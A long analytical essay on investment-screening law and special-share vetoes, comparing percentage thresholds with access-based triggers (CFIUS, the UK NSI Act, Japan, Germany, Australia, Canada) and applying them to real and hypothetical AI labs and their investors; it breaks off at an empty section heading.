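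The Rolls-Royce special share also gives the government an ordinary veto. The company needs the government's written consent before it disposes of a material part of either its whole group or its nuclear business, which makes reactors for submarines. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25 percent of the net assets or of the average profits over the last three years, or if its price is at least 25 percent of the net assets. If the deal would end the company's control of a subsidiary engaged in nuclear work, the whole subsidiary counts, even if Rolls-Royce keeps some of its shares. The government can ask the auditors to settle the values. BAE's special share contains no veto of this kind.

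Only connected sales count together. Five unconnected sales over several years, each of 20 percent of the remaining nuclear business, would leave about a third of it, and none would need consent on its size alone.

The veto would work badly at an AI lab. Suppose Tarn has net assets of $40 billion and sells a copy of its best model's weights for $2 billion. The price is 5 percent of net assets, far below the 25 percent threshold. The weights may barely appear in the accounts, because companies generally have to treat research spending as an expense rather than an asset. The profit test doesn't help if Tarn is losing money. Tarn also keeps its own copy, so its lawyers could argue that it has not disposed of anything. A 25 percent test makes more sense for a submarine reactor factory, because the company no longer has the factory after selling it.

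Neither special share gives the government a say over which investors receive technical information. Britain regulates that through secrecy and export laws, which cover military reactors and weapons much more thoroughly than American law covers model weights. If a special share in an AI lab had only the same limits as the British ones, it would lack the laws that accompany them.

### Twenty-five, fifty and seventy-five percent

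Britain's general investment screening law, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, has been in force since January 2022. Under the Act, an investor gains control of a company when its share of the equity or votes rises above 25 percent or 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. In 17 sensitive sectors, investors must notify the government before crossing any of these thresholds, and a deal completed without the required approval is legally void.

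The odd wording at 75 percent comes from company law. Shareholders need at least 75 percent of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, which can amend the articles, so a holder with exactly 75 percent can always pass one and a holder with more than 25 percent can always block one. Unlike BAE's 15 percent, each threshold gives an investor a specific legal power.

An investor must also acquire something for the Act to apply. On a natural reading, the pension fund that crossed a threshold because Tarn's founders sold their shares would not have gained control. But the Act measures shares by nominal value, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021*, so a company with unusual share classes would still need a calculation like the one for Rolls-Royce.

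Below 25 percent, the Act lets the government call in a deal for review if a stake of any size enables the investor "materially to influence" the company's policy. This test comes from merger control. In 2007 the British competition authorities found that the broadcaster BSkyB had material influence over its rival ITV with only 17.9 percent of the shares, partly because many other shareholders did not vote. When turnout is below about 72 percent, a 17.9 percent stake is more than a quarter of the votes cast, which is enough to block a special resolution.

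Investors do not have to report deals that give only material influence, so the government has to find them. It can call in a deal even if nobody has reported it, according to the *Explanatory Notes* (2021) to the Act. The law firm TLT puts the time limit for calling in unreported deals at five years after completion, or six months after the government learns of the deal if that is sooner.

This division of labor is sensible because companies get a number to check, and the government keeps a power that no investor can avoid by stopping at 24.9 percent. But if the government orders an investor to sell its shares after the investor has studied an AI lab's weights, the order does not recover those weights.

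The Act also covers British investors, just as a special share in an American lab would cover American ones. In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Regime*. It called in 60 of the 1,220 it reviewed, or 4.9 percent. British investors were involved in 52 percent of the call-ins, more than Chinese or American investors. The government issued nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and only one blocked a deal. Mondaq suggests that the law may catch too many harmless deals, or that investors no longer attempt the risky ones, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

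A percentage threshold is easy to measure, but someone still has to decide which companies it applies to. The UK government is trying to reduce the number of filings by narrowing that group. In March 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* announced that companies using off-the-shelf AI would no longer have to notify, so that the rules would focus on those that develop or modify advanced AI. The change needed secondary legislation, which had not taken effect by late September, when RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* appeared.

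### Percentages in the CFIUS rules

The American rules also use percentages in several places. FIRRMA added its three access rights to a system that already counted shares.

The best-known equity threshold is the 10 percent limit in the control rule's exemption for passive investment. The exemption, which follows the Code of Federal Regulations section *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, applies regardless of dollar value. At OpenAI's November valuation, it could cover a $125 billion purchase.

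A stake of 10 percent or less loses the exemption if it comes with a board seat or negotiated control rights. A passive buyer with 12 percent doesn't qualify for the exemption either, but exceeding 10 percent does not by itself prove control.

At higher percentages, an investor's shares matter even if it promises not to vote them. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys half the voting shares in an American business where important decisions need more than half the votes, and agrees not to vote for ten years. The committee can still review the deal as an acquisition of control, because the company will still hold the shares when the agreement expires.

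Percentages also determine which deals the parties must report in advance. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets two separate tests and in most cases requires the parties to file at least 30 days before closing.

One test requires an investor to file if it acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor. The regulations set the thresholds at 25 percent of the votes in the American business and 49 percent of the votes in the investor. If a state owns 49 percent of a fund that buys 25 percent of Tarn, the fund must file, even though the state's economic share of Tarn is about 12 percent. If the state owned 48 percent of a fund that bought all of Tarn, this test would not require a filing, although the committee could still review the purchase.

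The other test concerns critical technologies that would need an export license to reach the investor. The investor's stake in the American company can be of any size, as long as the committee can review the deal. The test also covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the investor's votes. In the regulation's example, a company from Country F buys an American maker of a critical technology, and a citizen of Country G owns 25 percent of the buyer. Exports of the technology to Country G need a license, but exports to Country F do not. Filing is mandatory because of the 25 percent owner. It would not be at 24 percent, unless the owner belonged to a group whose holdings the rules add together.

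In this second test, the percentage limits how far up the chain of ownership the parties have to look. A special share could use a percentage the same way. If Tarn wanted to give technical information to a fund, it could check only those who owned a quarter or more of the fund, not the thousands of people with small stakes.

Access can override these limits. In another example, a foreign fund takes a board seat and 10 percent of a critical technology company, and one of the fund's limited partners receives the company's technical information as part of the deal. The fund does not have to file for its own investment because an exemption covers the way it is managed, but the limited partner's indirect investment is subject to mandatory filing.

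### Four countries that mix the tests

Japan, Germany, Australia and Canada each combine ownership with access, in different ways. In the table, Britain is included for comparison.

| Country | Percentage | What access or influence adds | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 percent of a listed company | An investor who gives up board seats and technical information can skip the filing | Since 2020 |
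| Germany | 10, 20 or 25 percent, depending on the sector | Board seats, vetoes or information rights can make a smaller stake count as a larger one | Since 2021 |
| Australia | 10 percent, or 5 percent with a business agreement | Influence over management or policy counts at any percentage | Since 2021 for national security businesses |
| Canada | None | Technical information combined with board or special rights requires a filing | Pending |
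| Britain | 25, 50 and 75 percent | Material influence allows a call-in but creates no duty to notify | Since 2022 |

**Japan** has the lowest percentage and the most useful exemption. Under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a foreign investor must notify the government before acquiring 1 percent of a listed company in a sensitive sector. The threshold was 10 percent until 2020. Most investors can skip the filing if they agree that neither they nor people closely connected to them will join the board, that they will not propose at a shareholders' meeting that the company sell the sensitive business, and that they will not seek access to its nonpublic technology.

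In the most sensitive sectors, called core sectors, an investor must also stay off committees that make important decisions about the business and must not send the board written proposals that demand an answer by a deadline. Even with these conditions met, the exemption covers only stakes below 10 percent of a listed company. Since 2025 Japan has also denied the exemption to investors who are obliged to help a foreign government collect information.

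These conditions closely resemble the American access rights, but Japan's rule covers an investor with 1 percent unless it gives those rights up, while the American covered investment rule applies only if a deal grants the investor at least one of them. Because the investor in Japan has to make the promise, the government does not have to search every contract for undisclosed access.

A special share in an AI lab could offer every investor above 1 percent the same choice. Index funds would promise at once to forgo access, since they never wanted Tarn's training methods. A chip maker that needed the architecture of the next model would have to ask for consent. The 1 percent floor would also exclude nearly all employees who own shares, whom a pure access test would cover. Founders would still need an exemption.

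Japan's 1 percent threshold for listed companies leaves a gap. A supplier could buy 0.9 percent of a listed lab, which would cost $11 billion at OpenAI's valuation, and receive the weights without reaching the threshold. The gap is narrower for unlisted companies, where buying even one share can require a filing. But an investor's promise only works if someone notices when the investor breaks it, a problem the Japanese system shares with any other access test.

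**Germany's** Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance lets the economy ministry review purchases by investors from outside the European Union once they reach 10 percent of the votes in a critical infrastructure company, 20 percent in a company working on listed advanced technologies, or 25 percent in any other company. The list includes some AI products, such as those that can carry out cyberattacks, but not every general-purpose model.

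Since 2021 the ministry has also been able to review a smaller purchase if the investor receives rights beyond its votes that give it influence comparable to that of a stake at the threshold. These rights include additional seats on the company's governing bodies, vetoes over strategic or personnel decisions, and certain rights to information. The investor does not have to report such a deal, but the ministry can open a review on its own initiative.

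If Hanmaru buys 8 percent of a German lab and may veto the appointment of its head of research, it has much more influence over that appointment than an ordinary shareholder with 20 percent, but much less over the dividend. There is no fixed way to convert vetoes into votes, so the ministry has to judge each case as a whole. The test also deals poorly with access to information, because an investor's engineer who copies the lab's training recipe gains no influence over the company and does the same damage whether the investor holds 8 percent or 28.

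Since January 2021, **Australia** has required foreign investors to get approval before acquiring a "direct interest" in a national security business, whatever the price. An investor has a direct interest if it meets any one of three tests: it holds at least 10 percent; it holds at least 5 percent and has a legal arrangement with the target relating to their businesses; or it holds any percentage and can influence or take part in the target's central management or in setting its policy.

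Of these countries' rules, the 5 percent rule comes closest to describing the suppliers that invest in AI labs. If an Australian lab were a national security business, a foreign cloud company with 6 percent of the lab and a contract to host its models would need approval, while a pension fund with 6 percent would not. Officials would only have to confirm the contract and the size of the stake, without proving that the contract gave the cloud company influence or technical information.

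This keeps much of the certainty of an equity threshold and applies it to the right investors, but it still misses a supplier with a 3 percent stake. The influence test might cover such a supplier, but that test is as vague as Britain's. An investor who receives technical information but takes no part in management may meet none of the three alternatives.

**Canada** has gone furthest toward a pure access test, but the test is not yet in force. A 2024 amendment would require investors in certain sectors to notify the government before closing, even if they buy only a small stake. Davies' *Investment Canada Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the amendment as pending because the government has not released draft regulations identifying the sectors. JD Supra's *Increased Investment Canada Act Review Thresholds Announced for 2026* likewise treats the filing as soon to be mandatory.

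The wording resembles FIRRMA's, but the investor must meet two conditions. It must be able to gain access to material nonpublic technical information or material assets, or direct their use. It must also gain either the power to appoint or nominate someone to the company's leadership or certain other special rights that the regulations will define. Under FIRRMA, any one of the three access rights is enough.

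Suppose Serra Funda buys 4 percent of a Canadian lab in one of the listed sectors and receives the complete weights of its best model, but gets no special rights and no right to nominate a director. It would not have to file under the Canadian amendment. It also would not have to file if it could nominate a director but had no access to technical information or assets. Requiring both conditions exempts many ordinary venture investors, but it also exempts the deal that would do the most harm at an AI lab, because a competitor that has the weights has little need for a director.

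The government could still intervene, because Canada can already review, on national security grounds, almost any foreign investment in a company with operations there, including minority stakes. Such a review can last more than 200 days, according to JD Supra. The amendment would only change who has to file before closing. The government would have to learn of the Serra Funda deal some other way, probably after the weights had left the company.

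## How the covered investment rules have worked since 2018

Canada's access test is not yet in force, but the American one has applied since November 2018, when a pilot program put part of FIRRMA into effect. The full rule followed in February 2020. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the public evidence consists mainly of its yearly totals and a few cases disclosed by reporters or the companies involved.

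### Filings and outcomes in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, published on 7 August 2026. All of the growth came from declarations, the short form of filing. The 2024 enforcement figures below come from two summaries by the law firm Wiley Rein, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
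|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations cleared | 91 | 92 |
| Declarations after which CFIUS asked for a full notice | 17 | 36 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
| Official inquiries into unfiled deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested for unfiled deals | 12 | 9 |
| Compliance visits | 79 | 40 |
| Civil penalties | 5 | None disclosed |

The committee cleared 66 percent of declarations in 2025, down from 78 percent in 2024. It could not reach a conclusion on 11 of the 2025 declarations, and the parties withdrew one. According to the parties, 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory and the rest were voluntary.

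More than half of the full notices went to an investigation. Companies withdrew 61 notices but refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to negotiate conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. The president issued orders against two more, so security objections ended nine deals in total. CFIUS cleared another 15 notices with mitigation agreements.

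Lapses in government funding paused deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total across 2025 and 2026. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) cautions that the long shutdown in late 2025 probably explains some of the year's changes, including the increase in withdrawn notices and the decline in inquiries into unfiled deals. A special share would have the same weakness if it relied on officials whose agencies can close, because a lab could not get consent for a funding round until they reopened.

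### Covered investments within the totals

The annual report does not separate covered investments from deals that gave a foreigner control. Even the 51 mandatory declarations include both, since the duty to file applies to some takeovers and some minority investments.

CFIUS also reports 166 cases involving critical technology companies, nearly half of all filings. It calls them acquisitions, but it also counted companies that had received "significant investments" from foreigners. The figure includes refiled notices and declarations that later became notices, so the number of separate deals is smaller. Japanese investors appeared in 20 of the cases, French investors in 16 and Chinese investors in eight.

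These figures do not show how many minority investments the committee reviewed, which of the three access rights brought them under review, how many it cleared, or whether any of the 15 mitigation agreements concerned a minority investor. Suppose that 100 of the filings were for small stakes with a board observer. The published totals are compatible with the committee finding problems with none of them, which would make the observer trigger look like a waste of effort, or with 20, which would make it look valuable.

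The declaration figures for 2018 and 2019 come closest to showing how the committee used its new powers, because until 2020 companies could file declarations only for a limited set of deals under the pilot program. Companies filed 114 declarations in those two years. The committee cleared 37, about a third, and could not reach a conclusion on 44. But the program also covered takeovers, and officials were still learning to use declarations, so the low clearance rate is weak evidence about minority stakes.

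A government with a special share could avoid this problem by publishing how many requests for consent it received under each trigger and how many it refused. After a few years, the drafters would know which triggers to drop.

### Deals that nobody filed

CFIUS looks for unfiled deals in commercial databases, news reports, classified intelligence, tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases. It looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62, and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after the committee contacted them but before it made a formal request.

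A filing request can lead to a forced sale. In 2025 the president ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American company it had already acquired. Wiley Rein cites the order as a warning to companies that close a deal without clearance.

This kind of search is better at finding takeovers than access. The purchase of a whole company usually appears in the press or in a database. A database may also show that a foreign fund bought 4 percent of a start-up, but not that the fund's engineers receive the design files, because that promise is in a private contract. To learn this, officials would need a tip from an employee or a reason to ask for the documents. The nine filing requests therefore do not show how much access the committee missed.

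In 2025 the committee also formally found twice that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing, and others continued to report that they might have failed to file. It disclosed no fines. The shutdown may explain part of the decline in enforcement, but Wiley Rein also describes the committee's approach as less strident.

### Promises to stay passive

Many foreign investors would rather give up some rights than make a filing. They sign a side letter, a short contract that accompanies the investment, in which they give up control, access to nonpublic technical information, board and observer positions, and involvement in decisions about sensitive technology. In its model contracts, the National Venture Capital Association calls these "DPA triggering rights," after the Defense Production Act. If Serra Funda signed such a letter and gave up its observer at Tarn Labs, its 4 percent stake would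 fall outside the test. Successful side letters don't appear in the committee's statistics, so nobody knows how many exist.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably count these letters as a success. Tarn gets its money and Serra Funda has no contractual claim to Tarn's secrets, which is what Congress wanted. A researcher can also point to the letter when refusing to answer a shareholder's awkward question. The regulations allow a penalty as large as the investment for an investor who signs a sham letter to avoid a mandatory filing.

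Critics can reply that the letter removes rights but does not change the relationship. Tarn's founders will want more money next year, so they have a reason to keep a large shareholder happy. If Hanmaru, the chip maker, signs the same letter, its engineers will still visit Tarn every week to install chips. They may learn about the next model's architecture under the supply contract, and nobody will be able to say whether they learned it as suppliers or as shareholders. The CFIUS definition of involvement partly covers this because it includes the "ability" to participate as well as the right, but a letter cannot remove that ability and officials cannot detect it by reading a contract.

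A private letter is also much harder to enforce than a promise to the government. CFIUS puts similar promises into its mitigation agreements. In 2025 these included limits on sharing technical information, restrictions on communication between a company and its foreign investor, and a duty to get approval before the investor acquired more shares or rights. The agencies that monitor these agreements can inspect premises, demand audits and appoint outside monitors, although they made only 40 visits in a year when the committee was monitoring about 234 agreements and conditions. The government is not a party to an ordinary side letter and often will not know that it exists, so if Tarn and Hanmaru both ignore theirs, few others are in a position to notice.

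The effect of a side letter therefore depends mostly on the investor. A pension fund gives up access it never wanted, while a supplier with engineers on site gives up only some of its access. A special share could require the government to be a party to any side letter from a supplier.

### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

Rain AI was a Silicon Valley start-up that designed AI chips modeled on the brain. Sam Altman invested in it in 2018. In 2022, Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain AI's $25 million funding round. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that CFIUS had since told the fund to unwind the investment. Prosperity7 sold its shares to Grep VC, another Silicon Valley investor.

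The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The committee declined to discuss the case, and neither the company nor the investors replied to requests for comment. Bloomberg linked the decision to growing American concern about Gulf funds with ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars.

The president has to publicly announce any order to sell, and the committee's table lists no presidential decisions for 2021, 2022 or 2023. The fund therefore presumably agreed to leave once it learned of the committee's objections.

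Neither the size of Prosperity7's stake in Rain nor the rights that came with it are public. Lead investors in venture deals often ask for a board seat or an observer, and either would have met the access test if Rain was a sensitive business. The fund may also have received technical information. Or CFIUS may have cared mainly about who owned the fund and needed one of these rights only to establish its authority. The case is good evidence that CFIUS will undo a venture investment in an AI chip company, but it doesn't show which right, if any, CFIUS considered dangerous.

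The remedy also came too late to undo any transfer of technical information. Prosperity7 invested in 2022 and left by the end of November 2023.

Rain later failed to find a buyer and lost almost all of its employees, according to The Information. OpenAI bought some of its patents. It had signed a nonbinding letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on Rain's chips but never bought any. Rain's technology was still at an early stage when the Saudi fund left, and many chip start-ups fail, so the failure should not be blamed on CFIUS.

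### G42 and Cerebras

Cerebras, a California AI chip maker, earned 83 percent of its 2023 revenue from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*, which reproduces an October 2024 Reuters report. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's stock by April 2025, which would give it a stake of more than 5 percent.

Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, argued that the committee had no authority over such a purchase, and in September 2024 asked to withdraw the notice. Companies need the committee's approval to withdraw, and the review was still delaying Cerebras's stock market listing in March 2025.

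SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters' sources, reported that the delay arose because the White House had not yet appointed the assistant Treasury secretary who oversees CFIUS. The committee's staff reportedly had the authority to approve the deal but were reluctant to take the political risk because it involved G42, whose connections to China had worried members of Congress. Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that it had obtained clearance, NBC Miami reported.

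The change to non-voting shares is odd under the access test, because voting is not one of the three access rights. Giving up votes makes it harder to argue that an investor has control, but it does not affect access to technical information, board positions or a right to be consulted. G42's purchase could be a covered investment only if it came with at least one of those rights, whether or not the shares carried votes.

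Non-voting shares may also become voting shares later. Cerebras's prospectus for its May 2026 stock market listing describes a class of non-voting shares, each convertible into one ordinary voting share. A foreign holder would have given up its vote permanently if the shares converted only on a sale to someone else, but only temporarily if it could convert them whenever it liked. In any case, ordinary shares carried little voting power at Cerebras after the listing, because another class, with 20 votes a share, had about 99.2 percent of it.

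G42's purchases probably gave it far more influence than a 5 percent vote would have. A company that depends on one customer for most of its revenue has a strong reason to consult that customer about its next product and to share technical details that help the customer use it. The covered investment rule does not apply to this influence because it comes from purchases rather than an investment.

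By December 2025, G42 was no longer listed among the investors in the chip maker Cerebras, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), but it was still a customer. G42 accounted for 24 percent of Cerebras's 2025 revenue, according to a summary of the company's stock market filing by Quartr, a financial data service. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specializes in AI, accounted for another 62 percent. Together, the two Abu Dhabi buyers supplied 86 percent of Cerebras's $510 million in revenue that year.

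The committee's reasoning is confidential, so it is unclear whether the committee accepted the argument about non-voting shares or cleared the deal on its merits. Press accounts also do not establish what technical information G42 received, or whether that information came from the investment or from the purchase contracts. The source determines whether the American rule applies.

### Effects on start-ups and foreign capital

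Access rules could harm start-ups by driving away foreign money, or they could have little effect because investors sign side letters. The committee's statistics can't show which is true, because they omit investors who gave up before filing.

A researcher might compare foreign investment in critical technology start-ups and in other start-ups, before and after the law. If the two had moved together until 2018 and then diverged, the law would be a plausible cause. However, outsiders cannot easily tell which start-ups have a product on an export-control list, so the researcher would have to guess from their industries. Other events also affected the same companies. China restricted outward investment from late 2016, the trade war began in 2018, and the pandemic arrived within weeks of the full rule taking effect.

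Choosing what to count is even harder, because venture databases record who invested and often how much, but seldom record information rights. Suppose a foreign fund made ten investments a year before the law, each with an observer seat, and ten a year afterward, all with passivity letters. A count of deals would show no effect, although the law had changed every deal. If the number fell to six a year, the count would not show whether the missing four were risky investments or harmless ones that were not worth the legal fees.

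The evidence is better for the law's underlying assumption that foreign minority investors learn from the companies they invest in. *Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) studied investments by foreign corporations in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015 and found evidence that knowledge passed to the investors. In the paper's theoretical model, it can be best for the government to make such investments more expensive, even after accounting for the benefit to start-ups that could not otherwise have paid for their research.

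The study's data end three years before FIRRMA, so they cannot show whether the new test reduced the flow of knowledge. The study covers corporate investors, which have their own engineers and products, and its results may not apply to a sovereign wealth fund that only wants a return. A corporation may also invest in a start-up because it is already working on similar technology, so it is hard to tell what the corporation learned from the investment.

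### The America First Investment Policy

On 21 February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that directed agencies to make investment easier for allies and harder for China and other adversaries. It promised to welcome passive investment from every country, such as non-controlling stakes and shares without voting, board or other governance rights. Such investments must also give the investor no managerial influence, no part in substantive decisions, and no nonpublic access to technology, technical information, products or services.

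This description closely follows the access test but is stricter in two ways. First, on one reading, the policy requires an investor to give up its votes to count as passive, whereas the regulation does not treat a shareholder's vote as involvement in decisions. G42 changed to non-voting shares five months before the policy, but the change fits the policy's language better than the regulation's. Second, the policy mentions nonpublic access to products and services, which would cover early use of an unreleased model through an interface. The regulation probably does not cover such use. The terms of a special share could adopt the policy's wording.

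The memorandum did not amend the regulation, so the narrower legal test still determines what CFIUS can review. But the memorandum shows that an administration generally eager for foreign money considered investments sensitive when they came with the same kinds of access.

Investors who want more than a passive stake are supposed to get faster treatment if they can show "verifiable distance and independence" from adversaries of the United States, as quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. The president called for a fast track based on "objective standards," according to Gibson Dunn (2026). Under the resulting Known Investor Program, foreign investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that the committee can spend less time reviewing them when they file one.

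The Known Investor Program has developed slowly. The Treasury began a pilot in May 2025 by asking several frequent filers for comments, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026). In February 2026 it asked the public for comments and first published its proposed criteria. These cover an investor's record with the committee and ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries, and they do not limit the program to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the full program had still not started in March. In August the committee was still calling it a pilot.

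The known investor program is based on much the same investor qualities as the "trusted investor" exemption that the Treasury rejected in 2020, but it offers only a faster review. A known investor that takes a board observer seat at a critical technology company still makes a covered investment. Officials still use the investor's access to decide which deals they may review, and its history to decide how long the review should take.

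The administration has been less willing to supervise promises of limited access after a deal closes. Under the investment policy, CFIUS was to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements and prefer concrete steps that a company can finish by a certain date. In 2025 the committee ended 23 agreements and conditions and adopted 18 new agreements. A promise never to read Tarn's training code has no end date, unlike a promise to move a server to Ohio, so somebody has to check that the investor is keeping it for as long as the code is worth protecting.

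## The two kinds of trigger applied to real investments in AI labs

The argument for access-based triggers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A government wants a veto over an AI lab so that it can control who obtains the lab's technology and who influences its decisions.
2. In AI labs, technology and influence do not go to investors in proportion to their equity.
3. They go more reliably to investors with written rights, such as a license to the models or a right to advise the management.
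4. The veto should therefore depend on those rights and not on percentages.

The first premise is reasonable because most of the case for a special share rests on secrets that anyone can copy and on decisions about powerful models. A government could still reject it if it wanted a veto mainly to keep a lab's headquarters in the country or to stop a bidder from breaking the lab up, since ownership itself matters for those purposes.

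The other two premises are factual, and two regulators have collected evidence about them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to supply documents about three partnerships between them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) contains the FTC staff's findings. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships under merger law. Both regulators were concerned with competition, not national security, and both redacted many details at the companies' request. Most of their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

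### Microsoft and the observer's seat

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by late 2024, making it the largest investor. Its formal role in OpenAI's governance shrank over the same period. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Microsoft never used this right, and the January 2023 agreement, which came with another $10 billion, removed it.

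On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft was told less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab, and a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. By the evening of 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But it considered Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events, because OpenAI's own executives and staff organized the petition and did most of the talking to the board.

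In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, seven months after the CMA opened its investigation, and press reports linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny. According to the FTC staff, a spokesperson said Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders.

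The FIRRMA board trigger would have covered Microsoft's right to appoint an OpenAI director from 2019 to early 2023, even though Microsoft never used it, and Microsoft's observer seat for about seven months. It would not have applied in the week when Microsoft's influence was most visible. It would also have missed Reid Hoffman, who was not Microsoft's appointee but sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until March 2023.

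### Material influence without control

British merger law recognizes three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The next is the ability to determine a company's policy by other means, and the lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly. Votes, board seats, supply contracts and financial dependence can all contribute to material influence. The CMA judges the whole relationship as it works in practice.

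Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but that it could not determine OpenAI's policy.

It traced that influence to money, computing power and intellectual property. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power until January 2025. After that, it had a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the exclusive host for the interface through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. It also had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI had to disclose certain information to it. In early 2023, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company that competed with one of Microsoft's products.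 The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision does not establish that Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple, another competitor.

This influence depended on how easily OpenAI could get what Microsoft supplied elsewhere, not on a particular percentage of OpenAI's equity. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that included the venture firm Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with several banks. The CMA considered that this made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, even though Microsoft added to its own investment in the same round.

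The case also shows that a regulator that waits for influence to become obvious can lose the chance to review it. The CMA decided in 2019 that the first investment did not merit an investigation, because OpenAI was not yet selling products in Britain. When it opened a case in 2023, it was too late to review the acquisition of material influence. It could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved up to a higher level of control, and it took almost 15 months to decide whether that had happened.

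OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and it and Microsoft announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the new corporation. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the weights and architecture, until 2032. Microsoft has no known seat on OpenAI's board.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with money and computing power while developing models that compete with its own. In November 2026, Anthropic projected in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of its capital stock after the listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both stakes consist of Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon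 at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through notes that can convert into shares. If all of them converted, Amazon would own 23.8 percent of the company, but it chose not to waive a cap on its stake. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the cap at 12 percent, which appears to conflict with a projected holding of 14.7 percent. The two figures may use different share counts. Drafters who set a threshold between 12 and 14.7 percent would have to specify which count applies.

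Two shares give their holders most of the control over Anthropic, and neither cloud company holds either one. A company owned by the seven founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

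But Amazon and Google have had other rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to address the company about its concerns. Google obtained a similar right to consult and advise in a side letter first signed in October 2022, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The published decisions leave out most of the topics these rights cover. It is also unclear whether the rights will outlast the listing, since private investors' special rights often end when a company goes public.

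The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant product in Britain, so the CMA had no jurisdiction either way. It found that Google did not have material influence. Google had no votes or board rights, Anthropic had other suppliers and funders, and internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google's interests.

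Two of the CMA's other observations would reassure a competition regulator more than a security official. The CMA noted that several other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and did not necessarily share Google's interests. Conflicting advice may reduce each investor's influence, but each additional adviser is another person who can pass on what Anthropic says during consultations. The CMA also observed that the frequent contact between Google and Anthropic was mostly technical. Technical contact gives Google little say over Anthropic's prices, but it is how engineers would learn to build a similar model.

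### What the cloud companies could learn

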